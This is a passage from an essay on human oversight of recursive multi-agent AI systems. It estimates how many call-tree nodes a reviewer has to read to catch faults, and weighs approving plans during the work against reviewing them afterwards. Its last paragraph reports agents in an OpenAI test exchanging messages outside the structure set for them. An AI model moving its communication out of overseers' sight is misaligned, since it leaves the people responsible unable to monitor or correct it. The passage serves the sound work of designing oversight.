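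These figures also depend on the person recognising a faulty node when they read it. If they recognised only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, they would find a fault only 26% of the time with the sample of 45. A 90% chance of finding one would require reading 338 nodes, which would take more than 11 hours at two minutes each. Two minutes of reading may well work better than a glance at a prompt, but someone reading a single node also has to work out what it was for.

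A bad division at the root affects all 1,110 nodes below it, so a person with limited time should start there. Reading the root and its ten children, then 45 of the remaining nodes chosen at random, takes less than two hours. Running each bottom node several times and voting on the answers can then correct some of the random errors the person misses.

Reading the divisions in time to change them is harder, because the agents in a recursive design create them as they work. The person would have to approve the root agent's plan, then ten more, then a hundred, while the agents waited. Reading them afterwards avoids the delay, but by then the agents have done the work.

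Someone who reads every node still relies on the recorded call tree, which may be incomplete. In a July 2026 test at OpenAI, agents exchanged messages outside the structure that the company had set for them.
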